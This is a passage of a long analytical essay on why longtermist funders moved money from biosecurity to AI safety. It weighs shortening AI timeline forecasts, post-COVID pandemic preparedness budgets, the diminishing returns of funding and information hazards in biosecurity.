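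The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding, about 5.5 in 2024 and 2025, was also higher than leaders had said they wanted and higher than the three to one implied by Toby Ord's risk estimates. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, then by Ord's estimates the next dollar in 2025 would have done almost twice as much good in biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund favoured AI even more that year, giving it 86% of its money and biosecurity 7%. Unless the funders thought AI safety was more tractable or had found better projects there, they must have thought the risk from AI was well over three times the risk from engineered pandemics.

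## Shorter AI timelines after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

After 2020, forecasters came to expect transformative AI much sooner, and this is the usual explanation for longtermists' move towards AI. On this account, surprising results from new systems led people to shorten their forecasts, and donors and job-seekers acted on the new dates. But funding followed late and unevenly, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift the forecasts caused.

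### What GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 added

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Before 2020, getting one to do a particular task usually meant training it further on thousands of examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which could often do a task without this further training, given a written request and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in its input. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64% of questions correctly with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with several. The last score beat every system that had been trained specifically for the quiz and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

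For forecasters, the comparison between model sizes mattered more than any one score. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) to 175 billion. On most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, and the larger models also gained more from the examples. GPT-3 worked much like its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, says participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue. If they were right, companies could make progress by buying bigger computers instead of waiting for a new idea, and anyone could estimate the pace of progress from budgets and chip prices.

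GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. The smooth curves also gave no indication of how large a model would have to be to transform the world.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3. It added more to the evidence that language models were useful than to the evidence about scaling, since people with no technical training could now use one for real work. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a larger step in ability. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, whereas the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long human experts take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. On its chart, which appears in Coefficient Giving's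 *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), GPT-3 could handle tasks of several seconds and GPT-4 tasks of several minutes.

### Forecasts from 2019 to 2023

Before GPT-3, AI researchers' timelines showed no sign of shortening. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey in which respondents, in aggregate, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered a similar survey a few years earlier, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

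In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report that became the standard forecast among longtermists. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated when developers would be able to train one, as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms became more efficient. She gave a 15% chance that this would be possible by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. She had done most of the work before GPT-3 came out.

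About two years later, Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the 50% date to about 2040 and the 15% date to 2030. She expected these numbers to be volatile, and readers found oddities in them, such as an apparent 10% chance by 2026 but only another 5% over the next four years.

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* lists Cotra's reasons for shortening her timelines roughly in order of importance. First, she had assumed that a transformative system would need to do almost everything a remote worker can, but by 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. If researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to one year. Her second, related reason concerned training. She had thought that a transformative model must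 be able to learn hard new skills quickly, which would make it very expensive to train, but she now doubted that the first such models would need this ability.

She called these changes "fairly gradual" and said she was not writing in response to any sharp change of view. She was the forecaster longtermists cited most, and her account fits poorly with the idea that a surprising system prompted her new forecast. New results did play some part, since progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. But she was also surprised that language models had produced so few valuable products, and took this as some evidence that they were less impressive than they looked. ChatGPT removed most of that doubt before the end of the year.

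In hindsight, much of the shortening looks like a correction to one estimate, the rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices held up well. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real gain was closer to 200%. She had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. As a result, usable computation grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At constant rates, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 12 years to close instead of 22.

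AI researchers as a whole shortened their timelines later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported the third in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, and 2047 in the autumn of 2023. The third survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found this made no notable difference to opinion.

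The survey is better evidence about the direction of the change than about the date. It asked half the respondents for the year when the probability would reach a given level, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Both were sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the forecast shortened whichever way the question was asked. But respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* said 2116. It is hard to see how machines could do every task by 2047 but need another seventy years to do every job. Predictions for 32 specific tasks, such as writing a hit song, had moved only one year earlier on average.

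Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has run two long-standing questions on when AGI will arrive. The "weak" version requires a system to pass a few tests, and the "strong" version also requires it to control a robot. In 2020 the strong forecast was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the strong forecast was 2040, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the weak forecast was 2028. Ten days after GPT-4 came out, Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported forecasts of roughly 2033 for the strong version and 2025 for the weak one.

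| 50% date | 2020 or earlier | 2022, before ChatGPT | 2023, after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | 2061 (in 2016) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Cotra | about 2050 | about 2040 | no update here |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | about 2070 | 2040 | about 2033 |

Metaculus forecasts mostly shifted before ChatGPT, as did Cotra's. The average AI researcher hardly reacted until afterwards. If longtermists were following Cotra or Metaculus, they had reason to prioritize AI a year or two before the rest of the world took notice.

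The Metaculus series was noisy, though. In April 2022 the forecast date moved sharply earlier, which seemed to halve the remaining time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) linked the drop to three new results: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently. The post expressed doubt that these were bigger advances than GPT-3. About 60 new forecasters, some 20% of the total, had also joined within days, so part of the drop may reflect a change in who was forecasting. The new date, 2036, was still later than the November 2020 forecast of 2032.

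Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well on shorter-range questions, expected AGI much later. In a 2022 tournament, they gave it about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. Forecasts also varied widely by method. When Epoch AI compared them, models based on how AI works, like Cotra's, gave dates around 2050, while one based on broad historical base rates gave a date after 2100.

### The spread in 2026

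Disagreement about AI timelines is still wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

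Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These timelines are long by longtermists' current standards. But the survey predates the autumn's results in mathematics, and its nearer-term forecasts already seemed to underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. In early May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

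Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is at the other end of the range. Earlier in the year Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He changed his mind largely because he had watched AI go from unreliable four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents had expected a result of that kind to take 27 years.

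Patel's argument depends on AI research resembling the mathematics that AI does best. Toby Ord has pointed out that AI proves theorems much better than it asks new questions. Patel replies that AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands them, so a tireless solver of well-defined problems would help them even more than it helps mathematicians. He thinks that once such solvers take over AI research, many years of progress could happen in one. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who trains language models, disagrees with this last step. Lambert expects superhuman engineering within a few years, which would make experiments far easier to run, but doubts that this will make the models dramatically different in nature.

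Even people on opposite sides of the timelines debate now give fairly high probabilities of very capable AI arriving soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Ege Erdil put the chance of AI that surpasses any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, with a median of 2040 for full automation, while fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

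### What a sooner date does to the risk

A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would then lead to catastrophe, would put the risk within the decade at 10% × 20%, or 2%. If new results persuaded the donor that the chance of that AI arriving within ten years was 50%, the risk estimate would rise fivefold to 10%, even though the donor's view of how dangerous the technology is had not changed.

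A longtermist, however, should care almost as much about a catastrophe in 2070 as about one in 2030, because either would destroy nearly the same future. Although the risk within the decade has grown fivefold, the risk over the whole century has grown by a factor of only 1.6. Ord's 10% estimate for this century combined a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity with the same 20% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of building it rises to 80%, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate for AGI, the risk over the century is 16%.

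Shorter timelines therefore give longtermists a strong reason to spend on AI this year rather than in ten years, but a weaker reason to think it a bigger problem than before and rank it higher. One could argue that the 20% should rise too, because the world would have less time to prepare. At 30%, the donor's risk within the decade would be 15%.

### The reasons that organisations gave

80,000 Hours' turn to AGI in 2025 is the clearest case of forecasts changing a decision. In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and that five years earlier most of its staff would have predicted a much later date. It added that there was still time to influence the technology before laws and norms were set. 80,000 Hours planned more headhunting for AI roles and set a higher standard for listing other jobs.

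Readers objected that no newer organisation could replace a careers service that covered many causes and had built up search rankings and trust over thirteen years. One reader argued that if transformative AI was five years away, people working on nuclear war and pandemics needed to be doing their best work now, and wanted a separate organisation for AI. Staff replied that they might still build a separate site, but had to decide what to do with the resources they already had. They added that their existing website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was.

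80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so shorter timelines can't explain that ranking. Many staff already thought AI was the most important problem, and the careers advisers had been giving priority to people interested in AI, though the podcast had covered a wider range of topics. The new forecasts seem to have led the rest of the organisation to act on the ranking.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to "AGI within the next decade". It now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It didn't change its strategy. It had said from the start that it would need strong evidence to do so, and 2035 is still soon. Even so, the exact date in the announcement can't have mattered very much.

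Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its March 2026 letter that people with short AI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had spent most of his time there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. For several years he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. Since he admits he was wrong, he is probably not just justifying what he already wanted to do.

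In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking reported a similar shift in a post explaining why the organization was scaling up so fast. The post cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and daily use of AI at work. A team formed the previous year is planning for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of dates. But the post adds that most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. If that is right, the forecasts may explain the speed of the expansion better than they explain the choice of cause.

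Its other main reason was the prospect of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is more useful to them than money in two years, and Coefficient Giving wanted them to be ready for a larger increase in funding later. Berger expected the AI boom to create much of the new philanthropy. The same boom shortens timelines, makes people rich and gives safety researchers better systems to study, so AI funding could have grown quickly even if nobody at Coefficient Giving had changed a forecast. This makes it harder to tell whether the reasons Coefficient Giving gave were what caused the growth.

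### Did money and attention follow the forecasts?

The timing partly fits this explanation. EA members' ratings of AI as a cause rose steadily between 2020 and 2022, while Cotra's and Metaculus's AI timelines shortened. The rise began too early for ChatGPT to have started the movement's turn to AI, though GPT-3 might have contributed.

But many longtermists, including Ord, had put AI first when they thought advanced AI was probably decades away. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Leaders' preferred ratio of AI to biosecurity funding barely changed between 2019 and 2024. That ratio should have risen a lot if shorter timelines had driven their view of the two causes.

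Funding fits the shorter-timelines explanation even less well. Open Philanthropy's published AI grants fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, even though Cotra, one of its researchers, had already shortened her AI timeline by a decade. Open Philanthropy may have had too little to fund. In his letter, Berger recalls that a lack of talented people and strategic clarity had held the field back in its early years, and he concedes that the technical safety team started slowly.

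In 2025, Coefficient Giving doubled its AI commitments even though AGI forecasts moved later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which follows individual forecasters, shows that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Of those forecasters, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his date earlier in 2025. Metaculus's 50% date for AGI slipped by two years in 2025, to 2033.

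The timelines explanation could still hold if donors respond to the general level of the forecasts, and with a delay. A slip from 2031 to 2033 hardly matters to someone who used to expect 2070, and grants made in 2025 may reflect plans from 2024. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any increase in funding after 2020 would then support it. In the letter, Berger also gives a different reason for the 2025 increase. Better models had made experimental safety research more tractable, so the main bottlenecks were now money and talent instead of ideas. Coefficient Giving responded with an open call for proposals, and its technical safety giving more than tripled. Advances in capabilities can therefore attract money by making safety research more tractable, even if nobody's forecast changes.

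The timelines explanation fits 2026 better. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations. By September, giving was on course to almost triple, with $352 million committed in August alone. Forecast timelines had shortened in the meantime, though perhaps not by much. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, reported dates only slightly sooner than before. Expected new money and faster grant approval probably also explain some of the increase.

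### Less time for extra work to matter

Shorter timelines raise the risk from AI, but they also reduce how much an extra dollar or career can lower that risk, and the second effect could cancel the first. If transformative AI is three years away, for example, a student who starts a doctorate in AI safety today will finish too late, and a new institute may still be hiring when the technology arrives.

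Under the old forecast, transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 40% chance of arriving later in the century. Under the new one, the chances are 50% and 30%. Suppose a grant would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AI arrives later, but by only half a point if it arrives within ten years, because the work would have less time to take effect. The grant's expected benefit is (10% × 0.5) + (40% × 2) under the old forecast and (50% × 0.5) + (30% × 2) under the new one, which both equal 0.85 points. With these probabilities, shorter timelines make the grant more valuable only if it does more than a quarter as much good when AI arrives within ten years as when it arrives later.

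Projects that need years to grow are less likely to pass that test. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it ran several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each, and it reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in the field. An equally small programme that started in 2026 would need years to grow that much, and it wouldn't have that long if Patel's or Kokotajlo's forecast is right. Tests on existing models, help for experienced people changing jobs and advice on laws now being drafted can all produce results within a year or two.

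Safety research done close to the arrival of transformative AI also has an advantage over earlier work. In 2015 researchers had to guess what dangerous systems would look like, but now they can experiment on models that share many of the relevant features. If this makes their work several times more productive, a few good years could achieve more than the previous decade. The advantage is smaller for anyone who thinks safety will need a slow conceptual breakthrough. Someone who thinks the outcome is already settled has no reason to put more money into AI safety, however soon they expect transformative AI.

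## Whether COVID-19 made pandemic preparedness less neglected

Another explanation for the turn to AI is that COVID-19 made biosecurity less neglected. If governments were going to spend billions on pandemics, a longtermist's next dollar would do less good there than before, and AI would look better by comparison. US spending grew, but Congress never funded most of the White House's 2021 preparedness plan, and only a small part of the spending addresses the worst engineered pandemics.

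The argument that COVID-19 made pandemic preparedness less neglected dates from the start of the pandemic. Linch (2020) weighed two lessons of the outbreak in *Should recent events make us more or less concerned about biorisk?*, eight days after the World Health Organization declared it a pandemic. The first was that governments were coping surprisingly badly with a natural virus, which was a reason to worry more about an engineered one. The second was that COVID-19 looked like a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts everyone before the worst one. People had long expected biology, unlike AI, to produce warning shots. Linch therefore expected governments, large donors outside EA, public health workers and talented young people to become much more concerned about pandemics.

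Gregory Lewis described a less hopeful pattern that same year in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He wrote that health security goes through cycles of panic and neglect, in which each disaster prompts a burst of effort that fades when no new disaster follows.

### What Congress paid for

President Biden's American Jobs Plan, an infrastructure proposal from March 2021, included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. In September the White House published a plan to spend $65 billion over ten years. More than a third of the money was for vaccines against every family of viruses that infects people. The rest covered things that longtermists also wanted, such as early warning through genetic sequencing, better protective equipment and safer laboratories.

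The administration told Congress that $15 billion would be enough as a first payment for pandemic preparedness. According to *Time for Congress to make a down payment*, an op-ed in The Hill by Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a House committee put $16 billion in its bill, but senators were privately discussing $8 billion at most. By March 2022 the bill contained $2.7 billion, according to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022), and it never became law.

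The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that public support was probably at its peak and that later bills would be less likely to pass. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so the institute calculated that if such a pandemic comes once a century, preventing it is worth up to $160 billion a year. That figure assumes the spending would prevent every such pandemic, but a programme that prevented one in ten would still be worth $16 billion a year, more than twice the yearly cost of the White House plan.

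The administration kept asking for preparedness funding, and its 2023 budget proposed $88.2 billion over five years on top of ordinary annual funding, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). Congress didn't provide it, and the administration asked for $20 billion instead in its 2024 budget. In Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024), Jane Knisely, who coordinated pandemic preparedness at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said of the 2021 plan, "Unfortunately, it was not resourced." Congress had at least created a permanent White House office to coordinate the work.

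The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the 2006 law behind much of the health department's emergency work, lapsed at the end of September 2023. That summer, 19 Republican members of Congress had written that its renewal should not get a vote without major reforms. They wanted funding returned to pre-COVID levels and limits on the government's power to require vaccination. Spending continued after the lapse, since Congress can fund a programme even when the law authorising it has expired. In March 2024, Axios reported that a spending package included $65 million more for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and $15 million more for the national stockpile, but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money.

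Larger cuts followed in 2025. *A New Era in Health Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes extensive reductions in staff, funding and programmes early in President Trump's second term. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development and withdrew from the World Health Organization. CSIS was still urging Congress to renew the lapsed preparedness law.

A figure from July 2026 is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because it is an estimate of need, not a formal budget request, and ignores competing priorities. In its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency, put the need for vaccines, drugs and other medical defences at $53.5 billion over the next three fiscal years. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies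 say they need a big funding bump* compares this with the $20 billion that the agencies would get if funding stayed flat. Such estimates are routine, and ASPR's previous edition projected a shortfall of $46.4 billion over five years.

Congress provided much less, $6.7 billion for this work in fiscal year 2025, and the president proposed about the same for 2026. Within that total, his proposal would cut BARDA's budget by 17% and the stockpile's by 23%, while giving the National Institutes of Health 23% more for research.

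### International money

The main new international source of money was the Pandemic Fund, which world leaders set up in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. According to Fortune's *Two years ago world leaders established a global pandemic fund* (2024), the fund had awarded $885 million to 47 projects by October 2024 and attracted another $6 billion from the countries themselves and from development banks. It expected to use up most of its money by the following June and asked for at least $2 billion more.

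It had pledges for half of that by mid-2025. The United States had pledged two-thirds of this money, $667 million, but The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) doubted that the U.S. share would arrive. Without it, the fund would have about $333 million for two years.

The World Health Summit's *Without a comprehensive approach and investments in global health* reports that global health aid also fell by 21% in 2025, with cuts of about 67% by the United States and 39% by Britain. Most of that money was not for pandemics, but the clinics and laboratories that deal with ordinary diseases are often the first to detect a new one.

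Total spending is still large. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks. That estimate predates the cuts. According to the same estimate, work on the most catastrophic pandemics was especially neglected.

### Pandemic fatigue

People who had worked on pandemic policy noticed early that policymakers were losing interest. In 2023 Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, interviewed several of them for a guide to the field. Jason Matheny, who had led White House technology and national security policy before heading the RAND Corporation, said policymakers were "sick and tired of hearing about the pandemic" and of paying for it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said officials had COVID fatigue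 and even less interest in threats bigger than COVID-19.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* reports that many traditional philanthropists were tired of the subject as well. Some funders withdrew, and the collapse of FTX removed millions of dollars more. A former senior official said that work on the worst biological risks would not get funded without philanthropists.

Congress's record supports the claim of a shortage, though one would expect the people interviewed and the guide to stress it. The interviewees had spent much of their careers on these risks, and the guide invites donations to a Founders Pledge fund. And if officials and donors leave because they are tired of the issue, the field becomes less crowded and the next dollar there more valuable.

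### General preparedness and the worst pandemics

Estimates of US spending differ enormously because they cover different things:

| What the estimate covers | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (Lewis) | 2019 | about $3 billion |
| US biodefence (80,000 Hours) | 2019 | $17 billion |
| US biodefence, excluding emergency COVID-19 money (Office of Management and Budget) | 2022 | $12.1 billion |
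| US civilian medical defences (ASPR) | 2025 | $6.7 billion |
| US biodefence (80,000 Hours) | 2026 | $27 billion |

Only the two 80,000 Hours figures are meant to be compared with each other. They show growth of 59% in seven years. If they are not adjusted for inflation and prices rose by about 30% over the period, real growth was a little over 20%.

A longtermist also has to ask how much of this work would help against a pathogen that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. In 2020 Lewis guessed that existing efforts were equivalent to about $1 billion a year of well-targeted work. He called the figure "quality-adjusted" because most of it came from programmes with other purposes that happened to help. For example, systems that detect small outbreaks can also detect large ones, and checks on dangerous materials hinder both weak and strong attackers. He thought most existing programmes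 only roughly matched a longtermist's priorities.

Figures from the Office of Management and Budget give some idea of the mismatch. Of the $11.3 billion requested for 2023, its table assigns $5.9 billion to preparedness and $264 million to prevention. The accompanying text puts prevention at 6% of the total, although the table implies 2%, and agencies left $2.9 billion uncategorised. ASPR's 2026 estimate of need includes more money for pandemic influenza than for any other single threat, followed by drugs for drug-resistant infections. Lewis had excluded drug resistance from his list of catastrophic risks.

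Some of the gaps that were cheapest to close remained open. When Lewis wrote, the treaty that bans biological weapons had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, has estimated that enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years. That averages $2.5 billion a year, about 2% of what the world spends on outbreaks, yet many countries still don't have enough stockpiled. Respirators are especially important for engineered pandemics because they should work even against a pathogen designed to evade every vaccine and drug.

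Governments support some such projects. The 2026 US budget includes money for a "biothreat radar" to detect new pathogens, and Britain is testing a system that monitors data from diagnostic laboratories. ASPR also prioritizes technologies that work against many threats. Together with new infectious diseases, these make up about 65% of its estimated five-year need. If Congress funded that estimate in full, the case that governments had crowded out philanthropists would be much stronger.

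### How much the next dollar lost

If US biodefence spending is a proxy for all resources in the field and returns are logarithmic, its growth from $17 billion to $27 billion reduces the value of the next dollar to 17/27 of what it was, a fall of 37%.

Suppose a donor divides money between AI and biosecurity in proportion to what the next dollar would achieve in each. If the donor split the money evenly before the pandemic, the growth in US biodefence spending since then would shift the split to about 1.6 to one in favour of AI. Coefficient Giving's actual ratio was above five to one in 2024 and 2025. For that growth alone to produce a five-to-one ratio, US biodefence spending would have had to reach $85 billion a year.

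A donor who funds only the best option could react much more sharply, because when two fields are almost tied, a 1% change can decide which one gets all the money. But such a donor would have stopped giving to biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy never did.

The 37% may also be too high, because it assumes that the new money was as relevant to the worst pandemics as the old. If $1 billion was already going to relevant work and only $100 million of the extra $10 billion added to it, the next dollar lost just 9% of its value.

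One could argue instead that 37% is too low, because annual budgets leave out emergency spending. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, cost $18 billion, more than a year of biodefence spending before the pandemic. The money was temporary, but the vaccine technology and trial networks it helped build remain. Resources in Cotton-Barratt's formula properly means everything spent to date, so the total should include this emergency spending. But it should also include decades of earlier spending, which makes the proportional increase smaller. Better vaccines may also do little in the first months of an outbreak if somebody has designed the pathogen to defeat them.

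### The same formula applied to AI

By this reasoning, AI lost far more of its appeal than biosecurity did. The table applies the formula to each field, using the grant totals for longtermist donors where they are available:

| Resources counted | Before the pandemic | Later | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biodefence | $17 billion (2019) | $27 billion (2026) | down 37% |
| Longtermist biosecurity grants | $41 million a year (2017–19) | about $20 million a year (2020–23) | about doubled |
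| Longtermist biosecurity grants | $41 million a year (2017–19) | $65 million (2025) | down 37% |
| Longtermist AI grants | $40 million a year (2017–19) | $351 million (2025) | down 89% |

The later grant figures cover only Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, so they understate the growth in AI funding and may exaggerate the dip in biosecurity funding. Even so, anyone who left biosecurity because it had become crowded should have been much more worried about crowding in AI.

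Defenders of the move to AI can answer that the level of resources matters as well as the growth, and AI safety started with far less. In 2020 Lewis estimated that AI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year, so his $1 billion estimate for biological risks was perhaps 25 times as much. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety became somewhat less neglected when interest surged in 2023 but is still more neglected than biosecurity, which it counts as a reason to favour AI.

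AI's advantage in neglectedness is shrinking fast. If Lewis's $1 billion has grown in line with US biodefence spending, it is now about $1.6 billion, while Coefficient Giving alone is on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. The two fields may soon be about equally neglected if we count only work that bears on the worst outcomes. AI still looks far more neglected when compared with the full $27 billion, but most of that money has little to do with the risks that longtermists care about.

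A better answer is that estimates of AI's scale and urgency also rose. Between the late 2010s and 2025, the value of the next dollar fell about 5.5 times as much in AI as in biosecurity, measuring AI funding by grants and biosecurity funding by US biodefence spending. To remain as appealing relative to biosecurity, AI therefore had to become about 5.5 times as important or tractable by comparison. For the earlier donor whose timelines shortened, the risk from AI within a decade rose fivefold, which nearly makes up the difference. Judging by risk over the whole century, which rose only 1.6-fold, the donor would also have to think AI safety about 3.5 times as tractable as before.

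Some donors may well have thought AI safety work had become more tractable, since better models had made safety experiments easier. If so, they moved money because of their view of AI, and crowding in biosecurity contributed little to their decision.

### Who acted on the belief

Longtermists could still have left biosecurity because they wrongly believed that governments had taken it over. Linch and others expected governments to take on the work, and the belief was natural in late 2021, when Congress was debating billions in funding. But examples of anyone moving money or changing careers for this reason are hard to find.

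Open Philanthropy, the largest longtermist funder, drew the opposite conclusion, writing that COVID-19 had "strengthened our resolve" to prevent something worse. It saw relatively little philanthropic support for the field and thought donors had a different role from governments. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, says it still concentrates on technological risks. Ordinary public health budgets are less likely to cover these than any other part of the field.

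Other philanthropists had not filled the gap. In November 2021, Inside Philanthropy's *As the COVID Fight Continues, Who’s Funding Surveillance* found "scant support from philanthropy" for biosecurity and named Open Philanthropy, the Rockefeller Foundation and Skoll as exceptions. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a survey of donors, argued that effective altruists should pay more attention to funders outside their movement, but a reader disputed how much of those funders' money was relevant to the movement's concerns.

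EA members' opinions don't fit the crowding explanation either. Their average rating of biosecurity rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, when hopes for large government budgets were highest, and fell after 2022 as those hopes faded.

80,000 Hours treats the size of the biosecurity field as a reason to prefer AI, but this crowding existed before the pandemic and so can't explain a change after it. In 2020, Lewis compared the two fields using 2019 spending and concluded that biological risks should be a "more junior" part of longtermists' work than AI, though not by a huge margin. He also pointed out that few people in biosecurity made the worst risks their top priority, which left good opportunities for those who did.

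The timing of grants is the best evidence on the other side. Longtermist biosecurity funding seems to have dipped between 2020 and 2023, while US policymakers were discussing large sums, and it more than doubled in 2025 as the US government cut back. Donors who tracked neglectedness closely might have given this way. But AI grants also doubled in 2025, so biosecurity grants could have grown just because a funder was spending more on both.

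## Information hazards and the slow growth of biosecurity work

Biosecurity researchers withhold some of what they know, and several of them think this has kept their field small. Newcomers can't assess a danger that nobody will describe to them, and advocates struggle to win support for precautions whose purpose they can't fully explain. AI safety researchers had less to keep secret and could recruit in public, but this was already true before the pandemic.

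### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Three of its categories matter most in biology. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general concept, because a capable person who learns that something is possible may work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a defender who publicly worries about one of them makes that search shorter.

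Attention hazards have precedents. In a 1999 email, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt 2018) describes a virology paper whose press coverage explained its dangerous implications to a much wider audience.

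Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing rather than try to suppress the information, since ignorance has dangers too, and that clumsy attempts at suppression can draw attention to a secret. He also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that access to secrets gives insiders status, and added that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

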